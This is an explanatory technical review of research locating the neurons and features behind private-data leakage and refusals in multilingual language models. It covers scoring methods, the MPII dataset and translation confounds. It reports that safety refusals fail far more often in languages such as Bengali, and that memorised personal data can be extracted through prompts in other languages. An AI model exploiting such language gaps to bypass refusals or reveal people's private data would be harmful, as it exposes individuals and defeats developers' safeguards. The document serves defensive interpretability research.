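# Separating language-universal from language-specific components for sensitive content in multilingual language models

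## Why a model's handling of sensitive content is compared across languages

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages. It sometimes reveals personal data from its training text, and it sometimes answers harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse. How often either happens depends on the language of the question. To find out why, researchers look for the parts of the model that help handle such content in each language and compare them across languages. Some parts are involved in all the languages compared, and others in only one or a few.

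Two findings about private data led researchers to compare how models handle sensitive content across languages. A model trained on a person's details only in English can also reveal them when prompted in Chinese or Spanish. A defence that acts on parts of the model located with English text protects people less well in other languages.

### Private data leaks across languages

In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 4,434 synthetic English texts containing people's names, jobs, email addresses and phone numbers. They used GPT-4o to translate the texts into Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Chinese. Then they fine-tuned three open models on the English texts alone. They asked the models for the personal details in all six languages, using questions such as "What is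 the job of" followed by the person's name.

To score the answers they used the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it ranks every token it knows by how likely that token is to come next. For a private string of n tokens, with r₁ the rank the model gives the first correct token and so on,

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n.

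Suppose an email address has three tokens, and they rank 1st, 2nd and 4th among the model's predictions. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. A model that always writes its top choice would get the first token right and the second wrong. So MRR measures how close a model comes to producing the data, and a value of 0.58 does not mean that the model reproduced 58% of the addresses.

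On LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, email addresses scored almost as high in Chinese (0.537) as in English (0.561). Scores for jobs were less consistent, and the larger LLaMA 3.1-8B scored 0.345 when asked in Chinese but 0.245 in English, even though it had been taught the jobs only in English.

The email figures need care because some addresses are easy to guess. One sample entry in the dataset gives Hiroko Sasaki's address as hiroko_sasaki@outlook.org, most of which anyone could guess from the name. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of guessing in 32 languages. In the largest model, the prompt already contained on average 90% of the text of correctly recovered email addresses, against 50% for the others. When the study kept only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to nearly zero. The similar email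 results in English and Chinese may therefore show mostly that a model can copy a name in either language, so jobs and phone numbers are better evidence of memory.

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from seven models that had not been fine-tuned for the purpose, tested on personal data from English web pages. Qwen2.5-7B, a multilingual model from Alibaba, gave 328 correct email addresses in English and 227 in Spanish, or 69.2% as many. For phone numbers, the highest such ratio in any model was 28.6%. Models trained mainly on English reached at most 16.7% for email addresses and 4.2% for phone numbers. A web search for a sample of the translated passages found no copies, so the models had probably not just read the same data in Spanish. Luo's caution about guessable addresses still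 applies.

The amount of leakage measured between languages depends on the scoring method. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in English and scored whether its full answers had the right meaning. The model scored 93 in English and between 10 and 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. When they asked the question in one of those languages but told the model to reply in English, the score rose by 27 to 61 points. The model could retrieve the fact from a question in another language but had trouble expressing the answer in that language. A measure like MRR, which gives credit for near misses, can detect knowledge that a test of complete answers does not.

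### Neurons, features and switching off

The defence that fell short outside English works on a model's neurons. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it up through the stack. Each layer adds something to this running vector, called the residual stream. A layer has two main parts. Self-attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately.

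A feed-forward block holds thousands of neurons. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, describe its work in a form that makes the neurons easy to see. Neuron i has two vectors of its own, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The block multiplies the incoming vector x with the key and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, which gives the neuron's activation:

Aᵢ = Act(x · kᵢ).

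The block's output, which goes into the residual stream, is the sum

A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + … + Aₘvₘ.

A neuron with activation 3 adds three times its value vector to the stream, and a neuron with activation 0 adds nothing. Researchers switch a neuron off by setting its activation to zero while the model runs, which removes its term from the sum without changing the stored parameters. If the model then ranks a phone number lower, the neuron contributed to producing that number.

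Studies differ in where they count neurons, so their counts are hard to compare directly. Wu and Dong count them in the middle of the block, as above, while Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, count the output coordinates of the block's weight matrices.

Some researchers prefer to study features rather than neurons, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of active units. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the activations, called a feature. Researchers can score a feature and switch it off much as they do a neuron. The word "component" covers both neurons and features.

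### A defence built on English

*DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence that finds the neurons that contribute most to a private output and sets them to zero. Dong and colleagues located such neurons with English texts, switched them off, and tested for leakage in six languages. Leakage, measured by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), fell by 23.2% in English but only by 10.0 to 13.8% in the other five.

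The gap is clearer in some models than in others. The MRR values that Dong and colleagues report for LLaMA 3.1-8B give a reduction of 21% in English and 8 to 14% in the other languages. For LLaMA 3.2-3B, the reduction is 19% in English and 16 to 19% in the other languages, so in one of their three models the English neurons were nearly as effective outside English.

Even where the gap is wide, the defence had some effect outside English. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a likely reason. The researchers used English prompts alone to find neurons involved in particular kinds of fact, such as who founded a company. Switching off 3,000 of them in a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy in nearly all of the five other languages tested. The neurons found with English prompts seem to include some that the model also uses for other languages. If so, DEPN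 switches off these shared neurons but misses the ones specific to other languages.

Refusals are similarly uneven across languages. Xie and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests in several languages, and it answered 9.84% of them in English, 11.74% in Chinese, 30.47% in Korean and 65.71% in Bengali. Its safety training worked far less often in Bengali than in English.

### The question, and who needs the answer

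Of the components involved with sensitive content, which serve every language and which serve only one?

Researchers usually start by collecting texts with the same sensitive content in several languages. For each language, they score every component by how much it responds or contributes to that content, and keep the highest-scoring ones as that language's set. They call the components found in every set universal and separate them from the rest of each set. Finally, they switch off the universal components, the remaining ones, or an equal number of random ones, and compare how much leakage or refusals change in each language.

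European data protection law gives individuals a right to have their data erased, so a developer who removes a private record from a model in English would want to know whether it is also gone in Korean. Removing a record in one language often leaves it accessible in others. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget facts in one of ten languages at a time and found that the forgetting mostly stayed in that language. However, their model had first learned the facts in all ten languages, which may have given it ten separate routes to each fact. Xiang and colleagues taught models facts in only one language and found that forgetting in another language sometimes removed much of that knowledge. A model that had learned in Turkish lost 55 of its 99 points in Turkish after it was made to forget in English, while a model that had learned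 in English lost only 16 points in English after forgetting in Turkish. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) likewise reports that how well forgetting transfers from one language to another is a poor predictor of how well it transfers in reverse.

Components shared across languages could make it easier to extend safety training to more languages. If the same neurons support refusal in English and in Bengali, training aimed at them might improve refusal in both. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) proposes targeting the safety neurons that well-resourced languages share with others.

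The third group's interest is less practical. It wants to know whether a model has one representation of a meaning that all languages share, or several that happen to agree. Sensitive content is a convenient test case because the outcome is easy to check, such as whether the model outputs a phone number.

### How the method came together

The idea of finding and switching off the neurons behind a particular piece of knowledge goes back to Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in text, sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each fact, they found about four neurons that contributed strongly to the right answer. Switching these off cut the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for neurons chosen only because they were highly active.

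In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied the method to private data, working only in English. They trained BERT on emails from Enron, the American energy company, which a government investigation had made public, and looked for the neurons responsible for recalling names and phone numbers. Dai's method scored one token at a time, so they had to adapt it to score whole strings of tokens. Switching off 200 neurons lowered a measure called exposure from 15.74 to 9.78 for phone numbers. Exposure drops by one each time the rank of the true number doubles, so a fall of about 6 means that the true number ranked roughly 60 times further down the model's list of guesses. The model still predicted email text almost as well as before.

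Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to compare neurons between languages, at first for grammar. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stanczak et al., 2022) found that neurons for the same grammatical category overlap between languages, and overlap more when the languages are closely related. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) examined neurons that help a model make verbs agree with their subjects. In XGLM, a model that writes text from left to right, languages shared more of these neurons than chance would predict, although most were still specific to one language. In a multilingual version of BERT, languages rarely shared them.

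Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) introduced the intersection step in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. They located the neurons for a fact separately in each language, kept those common to all, and called them language-independent. They argued that changing these neurons should change the fact in every language at once, and their editing experiments did better than earlier methods. Later work calls this kind of set universal and looks for it with private data instead of facts such as the capital of Tanzania.

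Studies disagreed about how much languages share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, found more overlap within language families. Wang and colleagues compared ten languages and found that German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French. They counted any neuron with an activation above zero on the last token, and this rather loose test may explain part of the disagreement. They also sorted neurons into those active in all ten languages, in some, in one or in none. Almost no neuron stayed in the same class from one example to the next, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a fixed list of universal neurons.

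In June 2025, Dong and colleagues combined the two lines of work by intersecting privacy neurons across languages, which separated a universal set from the neurons specific to each language. Several groups did the same for refusals in 2026. Xie and colleagues intersected safety neurons across languages, while *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined sparse-autoencoder features and found that refusal looks universal in some model families and much less so in others.

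## Choosing the texts: parallel prompts and comparison texts

A neuron that scores highly on a private question in Spanish may help the model recall the private fact, but it may also respond to any question or to any Spanish text. Researchers need two comparisons to tell these cases apart. Parallel prompts repeat the same question in every language, so the language changes but the meaning stays constant. Comparison texts are harmless texts in the same language, so they vary the sensitivity instead.

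| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Private | What is the job of Hiroko Sasaki? | ¿Cuál es la profesión de Hiroko Sasaki? |
| Not private | What is the capital of Ireland? | ¿Cuál es la capital de Irlanda? |

Dong and colleagues built data only for the upper row. The 2026 refusal studies built data for both rows, using harmful requests instead of private questions.

### The MPII dataset

Dong and colleagues call their dataset MPII, for Multilingual Personally Identifiable Information. The English texts come from the *PII* external dataset, a file of machine-written texts that a user of the data-science site Kaggle posted for a competition on finding personal data in educational writing. Each of the 4,434 entries is a short text about one fictional person, with the personal details labelled. The sample entry describes Hiroko Sasaki, a videographer who has made a documentary called "Voices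 of Resilience", and ends with Sasaki's contact details.

Linguists on the team checked GPT-4o's translations. The texts keep the same meaning across languages but differ in length, averaging 372 tokens in English, 414 in Chinese and 651 in Japanese. Adding up a neuron's contributions over a whole text would therefore give different scores for different languages even if the model processed the content identically.

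Privacy researchers had mostly used the Enron emails or a collection of European court documents. Both are only in English and seldom link a phone number to its owner. Prompts for such data, such as "My phone number is:", can test whether a model produces a real number but not whether it connects the number with the right person. The questions in MPII name the person, so they can test that connection.

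Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on the English texts for ten epochs (full passes). Their questions came from eighteen fixed templates, one each for jobs, email addresses and phone numbers in every language. Each prompt is a question with the person's name filled in, followed by "Answer:" or its translation, and the model continues from there.

The creator of the source file deliberately left some details out of the texts, according to the Kaggle description, but those details still appear in the file's other columns. A model cannot learn a phone number that its training text never mentions, so a question about that number measures only guessing.

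### Harmful requests and harmless ones

*Who Transfers Safety?* uses 802 harmful requests, each with a model-written refusal, and 1,000 harmless requests with ordinary answers. Both sets are available in every language studied, from English and Chinese to Afrikaans and Nepali. The method discards any neuron that scores highly on both sets in a language, because it probably does general work in that language.

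Xie and colleagues used parallel safe and unsafe prompts in six languages, and they too contrasted the two kinds within each language before comparing languages. Some neurons may be more active on Korean text whatever it is about. Comparing harmful Korean requests with harmless Korean ones cancels that effect, which would remain if the harmless requests were in English.

But harmful and harmless requests can differ in more than harm. Some neurons may react to alarming words such as "bomb", even in a harmless request. *Who Transfers Safety?* asked its improved model for a "Chocolate Bomb" dessert recipe to check that it still answered innocent questions. Similar requests would also be useful among the comparison texts, because they would expose neurons that respond to the word rather than the danger.

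### Strings that are the same in every language

Dong and colleagues score a neuron by how much it raises the probability of the private answer. When that answer is a phone number or email address, it is the same string in all six languages, whereas a job title usually changes in translation. Hiroko Sasaki's phone number, for example, is 098-3490-3437 in every language.

Even if a model stored personal facts such as phone numbers in separate neurons for English and Chinese, both languages would still use the same neurons to write the digits. Those neurons would score highly in both languages, so the procedure would classify them as universal. They are universal in the sense that they serve every language, and switching them off would reduce leakage in all of them. But they would also write the digits of a restaurant's phone number, so their high scores are not evidence that the two languages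 share a memory of anything private.

Dong and colleagues report no test of this, so it remains an inference from their published procedure. Their selection rule makes it more likely, because they keep a neuron only if it matters in at least roughly half of a language's examples. If the three kinds of question are equally common, a neuron that matters for phone numbers and email addresses, but not for jobs, can matter in two thirds of the examples and be kept. A neuron that matters only for jobs can matter in at most one third, so it is excluded. They also found that the universal neurons lie largely in the final layers, where a model's next token is determined, but this is weaker support because their language-specific neurons lie there too.

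Names may add to the problem. In Dong and colleagues' example question in Chinese, the name Ashok Ma stays in Latin letters, so part of the question is also identical across languages. The script of a name can matter inside a model. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) kept the language of the question fixed, varied how the names in it were spelled, and found strong effects in the middle layers. Luo and colleagues found that in languages with non-Latin scripts, models recovered email addresses from a person's name only when the name was in Latin letters.

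Luo and colleagues also measure how much of an answer already appears in the question. They remove punctuation and spaces, find the longest run of characters that the question and answer share, and divide its length by the length of the answer. For email addresses, they score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, leave out endings such as ".org", and average the two scores, weighted by length. In Hiroko Sasaki's address, all 12 characters of "hirokosasaki" appear in the question. The domain "outlook" has 7 characters, and the longest run it shares with the question is the "ok" in "Hiroko". The overlap is therefore (12 + 2) / 19, or 0.74. If a Japanese question gave the name in Japanese characters, the overlap would be zero.

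The most direct check is to select neurons using only the job questions, then using only the email and phone questions. If the job questions yield a universal set of about the same size, identical strings cannot explain much of the original result. Hobbies could serve as a second test, since Gigasheet's listing of the same source file, *LLM Generated External Dataset for PII Data Detection Competition*, shows a column for them.

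Even job titles need some filtering, because "journalist" is the same word in English and German apart from the capital letter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, had the same problem with ordinary facts, such as the capital of France. Of their 1,197 facts, 341 have answers spelled the same in English and French, compared with only one for English and Chinese. They left such facts out when they compared a model's internal representations of a fact in English and in another language, because the shared spelling would have inflated the similarity. The same filter would remove all the phone numbers and email addresses in MPII.

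A smaller universal set for jobs might not mean that the languages share fewer neurons. The models generally memorized jobs less well than email addresses, and weak memorization gives noisy scores, which can shrink the intersection. A fairer comparison would use jobs and email addresses that the model ranks about equally high.

### Neurons that help answer any question

Dong and colleagues score neurons on private questions without subtracting their scores on ordinary ones. A neuron that helps the model start an answer after the word "Answer:" could contribute to every private answer and so enter the set. Since the model answers questions in all six languages, such neurons would also tend to remain after the intersection and end up in the universal set. This is again an inference from the published procedure.

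There is some evidence that it happens with similar methods. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) used a score that, according to *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), is based on integrated gradients, as Dong's is. Some neurons repeatedly scored high for questions from unrelated fields. They represented option letters such as "A" and "B", or words such as "and" and "the", and the researchers moved them into a separate set of common neurons.

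*Who Transfers Safety?* found a much larger overlap. It compared the top 3% of neurons for harmful requests with the top 3% for harmless ones. Averaged over three models, 94.7% of the neurons selected with harmless English requests were also in the harmful list, and in Bengali the figure was 91.0%. Because the two lists are the same length, more than nine in ten of the neurons selected with harmful requests alone would also have been in the top 3% for harmless requests.

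Privacy neurons may be less mixed with general ones than the safety neurons are. The safety study scored a neuron by how much the model's output representation shifts without it, and removing nearly any useful neuron causes some shift. Dong's score uses the probability of one particular private answer, so it should favour neurons more closely tied to that answer, though it does not exclude general ones.

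The tests that Dong and colleagues ran don't show that their neurons are specific to privacy either. Switching off those neurons generally reduced leakage more than switching off random ones, but switching off neurons for answering questions in general would probably do the same. Their method also made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. On LLaMA 3.1-8B, average perplexity (higher means worse prediction) rose from 22.71 to 25.39. At least some of the neurons they switched off therefore seem to affect more than privacy.

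The remedy is to add non-private questions in the same form and language, and to exclude neurons that score highly on those too. The choice of questions determines which neurons are excluded. Asking for the capital of Ireland would reveal neurons that handle the question-and-answer format, but not neurons that write digits. To find those, researchers could ask for a company's public phone number. Asking for another private person's number would risk excluding the neurons they were looking for.

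It would also help if the model had learned the harmless facts in the same way as the private ones. The MPII texts allow this. For example, a question about the title of Hiroko Sasaki's documentary has a public answer, but it concerns the same person and training text as the questions about private facts.

### Translated text

Both lines of work rely on translation, usually from English, and this could distort the results in two ways. If a Korean sentence closely follows an English original, a model may process it more like English than it would a sentence originally written in Korean. The languages would then seem to share more than they do. A translated dataset also lacks harms that its English sources never covered, such as caste-based insults.

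*Who Transfers Safety?* answers this objection at some length, mainly by arguing that translation isolates language as the variable. Requests from native speakers would differ from the English ones in topic, context and sentence length, and any of these could change which neurons respond. This is a good reason to use parallel texts, but it does not fully answer the objection. Translated Korean differs from ordinary Korean, and the token counts in MPII show that translated texts still differ in length once tokenised. Still, it is hard to see how researchers could test whether a model handles the same content with the same neurons across languages without using translation.

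A second argument is less convincing. The translated requests activate the same neurons that the researchers had found with English, which they take as strong evidence of a shared representation. But those neurons would also activate if translated text resembled English enough for the model to process it like English, so the finding doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers add that they are concerned with fundamental safety topics, such as weapons, self-harm and extreme violence, on which cultures largely agree. That seems right for those topics, but it limits the conclusion to them, and some of the study's examples fall outside them. One is a request in Afrikaans for a joke about stupid blondes, which is not a universal category of harm. The researchers also concede that using English neurons as the anchor could impose English-speaking norms on other cultures.

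Awkward translation is probably a smaller problem for private data, since each question is a single short line. MPII lacks the variety of real personal data, which includes names in local scripts and phone numbers in local formats. Luo and colleagues collected names, email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages, which is much closer to the data models are trained on. But these details belong to real people, and to different people in each language, so the meaning is no longer the same across languages.

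Natively written texts are therefore more useful alongside parallel texts than in place of them. Testing the finished method on more languages does not make up for a lack of natively written texts if the test prompts are also translated, as they were when Xie and colleagues tested their method on Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian.

A better check is to select neurons from requests translated into Korean, and separately from requests on the same topics that Korean speakers wrote themselves. Researchers could also select neurons from two random halves of the translated requests, to measure how much overlap to expect when texts differ only by chance. If the native and translated sets overlap about as much as the two halves do, translation probably had little effect on the selection. If they overlap less, and the native set also shares fewer neurons with English than the translated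 set does, part of the apparent sharing between Korean and English came from translation. As a further test, researchers could translate the Korean speakers' requests into English, so that the parallel texts start from Korean.

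## Scoring components and selecting a set for each language

The set of components selected for a language, written P_ℓ, depends on how researchers score them. A score can measure how active a component is, how much the output depends on it, or how differently it responds to harmful and harmless prompts. These measures often select different components, so the choice of score affects how much the sets for different languages seem to overlap.

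### Scoring a neuron by the private answer

Dong and colleagues score a neuron by its effect on the probability of the private answer. For a prompt X and an answer Y of n tokens, they multiply the probabilities that the model gives the tokens in turn:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X) × … × P(yₙ | X).

Suppose a model splits "videographer", Hiroko Sasaki's job, into "video" and "grapher" and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying these gives the whole answer a probability of 0.4. Long answers get far lower probabilities. For example, twelve tokens at 0.5 each give about 0.0002.

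The simplest way to measure a neuron's influence on that 0.4 is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. But the gradient at the observed activation can understate the neuron's influence. If the neuron has already raised the probability close to 1, a little more activation barely changes it, so the gradient is close to zero even though the answer depends on the neuron.

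Dong and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues did for facts. The method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its observed value, β, and accumulates the gradient along the way. If g(a) is the gradient when the activation is a, the score is

Att = β × ∫₀¹ g(αβ) dα.

In practice, both groups approximate the integral in 20 equal steps:

Att ≈ (β / 20) × [g(β/20) + g(2β/20) + … + g(β)].

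Suppose a neuron has an observed activation of 3, and the probability of "videographer" at activation a is 0.1 + 0.3 × (a/3)². The probability rises from 0.1 with the neuron off to 0.4 at its observed activation. The 20 steps are at activations 0.15, 0.30, ..., 3, where the gradients are 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.20. The gradients sum to 2.10, and multiplying by 3/20 gives a score of 0.315, slightly above the exact integral of 0.3. Using only the final gradient would give 3 × 0.20 = 0.6, twice the exact value.

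The exact score of 0.3 equals the drop in probability when the neuron goes from 3 to 0. The same holds for any neuron changed on its own, so researchers could get the same number by switching off each neuron in turn. Gradients are useful because one computation gives them for many neurons at once.

Dai and colleagues seem to have used that shortcut. Their BERT model has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and processing a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. Moving one neuron at a time would take about 6.6 million gradient computations, which is not plausible in that time, while moving a whole layer together would take 2,160. With this shortcut, a neuron's score is its share of the layer's joint effect, which can differ from the effect of switching off that neuron alone. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, switching off one changes nothing, but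 both can receive a positive score.

Wu and colleagues extended Dai's score to answers of several tokens by dividing each token's gradient by the token's probability and adding up the results. That sum is the gradient of log P(Y | X), whereas Dong's published formula uses P(Y | X) itself. The two can rank neurons differently because the plain probability gives more weight to steps at which the whole answer is already likely.

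### Two thresholds

For each prompt, Dong and colleagues count a neuron as active if its score exceeds 10% of the highest score on that prompt. If the highest score is 0.315, a neuron needs a score above 0.0315. Neurons that make the answer less likely have negative scores, so they never count as active.

The relative threshold lets long and short answers contribute equally. A phone number's scores may all be tiny because its probability is tiny, but some will still exceed a tenth of the highest. However, neurons also pass when the model has never learned the number, because the highest-scoring neuron always passes if its score is positive, even if the scores are mostly noise. Wu and colleagues limited this problem by choosing names and phone numbers that their model had memorised. Dong and colleagues describe no such filter for selecting neurons.

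The second threshold, for consistency, is the share of a language's prompts in which a neuron must count to enter that language's set. The paper gives this threshold as typically 40% in its definition but as 50% in a later paragraph, where it attributes the value to earlier work.

The 40% rule keeps a neuron that counts in 45 of 100 Spanish prompts, but the 50% rule drops it. The choice of threshold can also change which neurons are universal. A neuron that counts in 60% of the prompts in five languages but only 45% in Japanese is universal under the 40% rule. Under the 50% rule, it drops out of the Japanese set and falls into the remainders of the other five languages. The paper reports the sizes of its sets but not which threshold produced them.

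Dai and colleagues used stricter thresholds for both. A neuron had to reach 20% of the highest score, and it had to do so in a minimum share of a fact's prompts, which they initially set at 70% and then adjusted.

### Activation at the last token

The other studies use four different scores, and they also differ in what they count as a component.

| Study | Component | Score | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
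| Dong and colleagues | Feed-forward neuron | Effect on the private answer's probability | Above 10% of the highest score, in more than 40% or 50% of prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Feed-forward neuron, after the non-linear function | Activation at the last token | Above zero |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Row or column of a self-attention weight matrix | Shift in the output without it | Top 3% on harmful prompts, minus top 3% on harmless ones |
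| Xie and colleagues | Output coordinate of a feed-forward weight matrix | Difference between unsafe and safe prompts | Top 5,000 in the model |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | Sparse-autoencoder feature | Mutual information with harmful answers | Top 5 in each layer |

Wang and colleagues' rule is the simplest. It counts a neuron as active if Aᵢ > 0 at the last token of the prompt, so it needs only one run of the model and no known answer. But the result depends heavily on the choice of token. Fewer than 0.8% of the neurons that were inactive at the last token were inactive at every token of the input.

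An active neuron may also have little to do with the answer. Dai and colleagues compared integrated gradients with using the neuron's activation as the score, adjusting both to select about four neurons per fact. Two facts of different kinds shared an average of 0.09 neurons under integrated gradients and 1.92, nearly half of each set, under activation. They tested only one language, but the same probably happens between languages, because neurons that are active on almost any text will appear in every language's set. An activation score can therefore make a model's languages seem to share much more than an attribution score would.

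Wang and colleagues used two further scores to judge how important the active neurons were. The contribution score is a neuron's share of everything the block's neurons write into the residual stream:

CSᵢ = |Aᵢ| ‖vᵢ‖ / (|A₁| ‖v₁‖ + … + |Aₘ| ‖vₘ‖),

where ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the neuron's value vector. A neuron with activation 3 and a value vector of length 1 gets less credit than one with activation 2 and a vector of length 5. The effective score also takes the correct answer into account:

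ESᵢ = E_r · (Aᵢvᵢ),

where E_r is the model's vector for the correct token, r. It is positive when the neuron pushes the stream towards that token and negative when it pushes away. This is closer to what Dong and colleagues measure, but it leaves out any effect the neuron has through later layers.

### Removing a neuron

*Who Transfers Safety?* scores neurons in self-attention. The query, key and value weight matrices determine what information each token receives from the others, and a fourth matrix writes the result into the residual stream. A neuron is one row of the query, key or value matrix, or one column of the fourth. The researchers chose attention because they expected it to route information, whereas feed-forward blocks mostly retrieve facts.

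Their score for neuron N on prompt x is the distance between the model's output vector with the neuron and without it:

Δ(x, N) = ‖M(x) − M_N(x)‖₂.

If the output is (2, 1) with the neuron and (1.4, 1.8) without it, the difference is (0.6, −0.8) and the score is its length, 1. The score has no sign, so a neuron that makes refusal more likely can score the same as one that makes it less likely.

The researchers average this score over all prompts of the same kind. A neuron that shifts the output by 10 on one prompt in ten and by 0 on the rest gets the same average as one that shifts it by 1 on every prompt. Dong's frequency rule would distinguish them. The method then makes its top-3% lists separately for each layer and subtracts the harmless list.

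*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reports that most safety neurons lie in self-attention, which supports the decision to look there. It also describes these neurons as language-specific. Xie and colleagues found a substantial set shared across languages, but they searched only feed-forward blocks, so both results could be correct for different parts of the model.

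### Comparing unsafe and safe prompts

Xie and colleagues call their score SCAR, for safety contrast with activation responsiveness. They average a coordinate's activation over unsafe prompts and over safe prompts in the same language, and Δ is the first average minus the second. They also compute ρ, the typical spread of the activation among prompts of the same kind. The score is

SCAR = z(Δ / ρ) + z(Δ).

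Here z standardises a value by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over all coordinates of the same weight matrix. The first term is higher for coordinates that separate the two kinds of prompt reliably, and the second is higher for coordinates with large responses.

The second term can outweigh the first. Suppose that Δ/ρ and Δ both have a mean of zero in one matrix, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4 respectively.

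| | Δ | ρ | Δ / ρ | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Coordinate B | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

Coordinate A separates unsafe from safe prompts much better, but B ranks higher because its activations are larger.

SCAR also leaves out coordinates that become less active on unsafe prompts, although a decrease can be as informative as an increase. Unlike the removal score, it does not measure whether the model's answer depends on the coordinate. Xie and colleagues tested that separately by switching off the selected sets.

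### Features that predict a harmful answer

*When Safety Speaks a Language* labels each example by the model's answer, where the other two safety studies label it by the request. Its features therefore distinguish harmful requests that the model answered from those it handled safely. For each feature, the researchers measure its activation s at the end of the prompt and compute its mutual information with the label y:

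MI(s, y) = Σ p(s, y) log [p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y))].

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, and a feature is on before 80 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Its mutual information is 0.28 bits. A feature that was on before every harmful answer and no harmless ones would score 1 bit, and one that was on equally often before both would score 0.

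A feature that activates mainly before harmless answers can be just as informative, so the researchers make the score positive if the feature's average activation is higher before harmful answers and negative if it is higher before harmless ones. They keep five features with each sign in every layer and acknowledge that five is a coarse choice.

The raw scores are hard to compare between languages because the maximum possible score depends on how often the model gives harmful answers. On a held-out set, Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.93% of the Hindi requests harmfully but only 19.64% of the Vietnamese ones. At those rates, a perfect feature would score 1.00 bits in Hindi and 0.71 in Vietnamese, so a single cutoff for both languages would favour Hindi. Taking the top five features in each language avoids that problem.

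### Why the sets are not comparable

Four of the five studies used a version of Llama 3.1-8B, so they are easy to compare. Some of the totals below are calculated from the model's published dimensions.

| Study | Components searched | Selected for English |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 458,752 feed-forward neurons | 2,166 |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | 327,680 attention rows and columns | about 510, if both lists are the same length |
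| Xie and colleagues | about 909,000 output coordinates | 5,000 |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | 1,048,576 features | 160 for harmful answers and 160 for harmless ones |

*Who Transfers Safety?* and *Safety Kernel* share two authors and both study refusals, but their sets of components cannot overlap because one searched only self-attention and the other only feed-forward blocks. Many neurons may contribute to a single sparse-autoencoder feature.

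Even the two studies of feed-forward blocks may use different units. Xie's 5,000 coordinates are 0.55% of those analysed, which implies a total of about 909,000, roughly twice the number of feed-forward neurons. In Llama models, two weight matrices feed each of these neurons, so Xie and colleagues probably counted the outputs of both. One of Dong's neurons would then correspond to two of Xie's coordinates.

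It is unclear what Dong and colleagues counted as a neuron. They report that privacy neurons make up roughly 2.7% to 4.5% of all neurons in each model. But the sets for all six languages in LLaMA 3.1-8B contain at most 3,965 different neurons, which is 0.9% of the feed-forward neurons and would be 3.0% of the 131,072 coordinates that the feed-forward blocks write into the residual stream. They may therefore have counted those coordinates instead, although their method comes from Wu and colleagues, who used the neurons in the middle of the block.

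The studies also score components at different points. Wang and colleagues and *When Safety Speaks a Language* use the last token of the prompt, Xie and colleagues average over the whole prompt, and Dong and colleagues score the production of the answer. A neuron that responds to dangerous requests may activate well before the model starts to reply. For all these reasons, a larger set or a larger universal share in one study does not mean that its model has more components for sensitive content.

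### Fixed sizes and thresholds

Selecting the same number of components for every language hides differences in how many the model uses for each. Suppose a model uses 8,000 components to refuse harmful requests in Korean and 2,000 in Bengali. Taking the top 5,000 in each misses at least 3,000 in Korean and adds at least 3,000 irrelevant ones in Bengali. The irrelevant components can also inflate the measured overlap between languages if they are general-purpose components that score fairly high in every language.

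Xie and colleagues chose the set size by trying different values on English and measuring how much the harmful-answer rate rose when they switched off the selected coordinates. The increase began to level off at around 5,000 coordinates, and they report broadly similar trends in the other languages. That makes 5,000 a reasonable choice, but they applied it to every language. Separate curves could show that one language levels off at 3,000 and another at 7,000, which would be more informative than a common limit.

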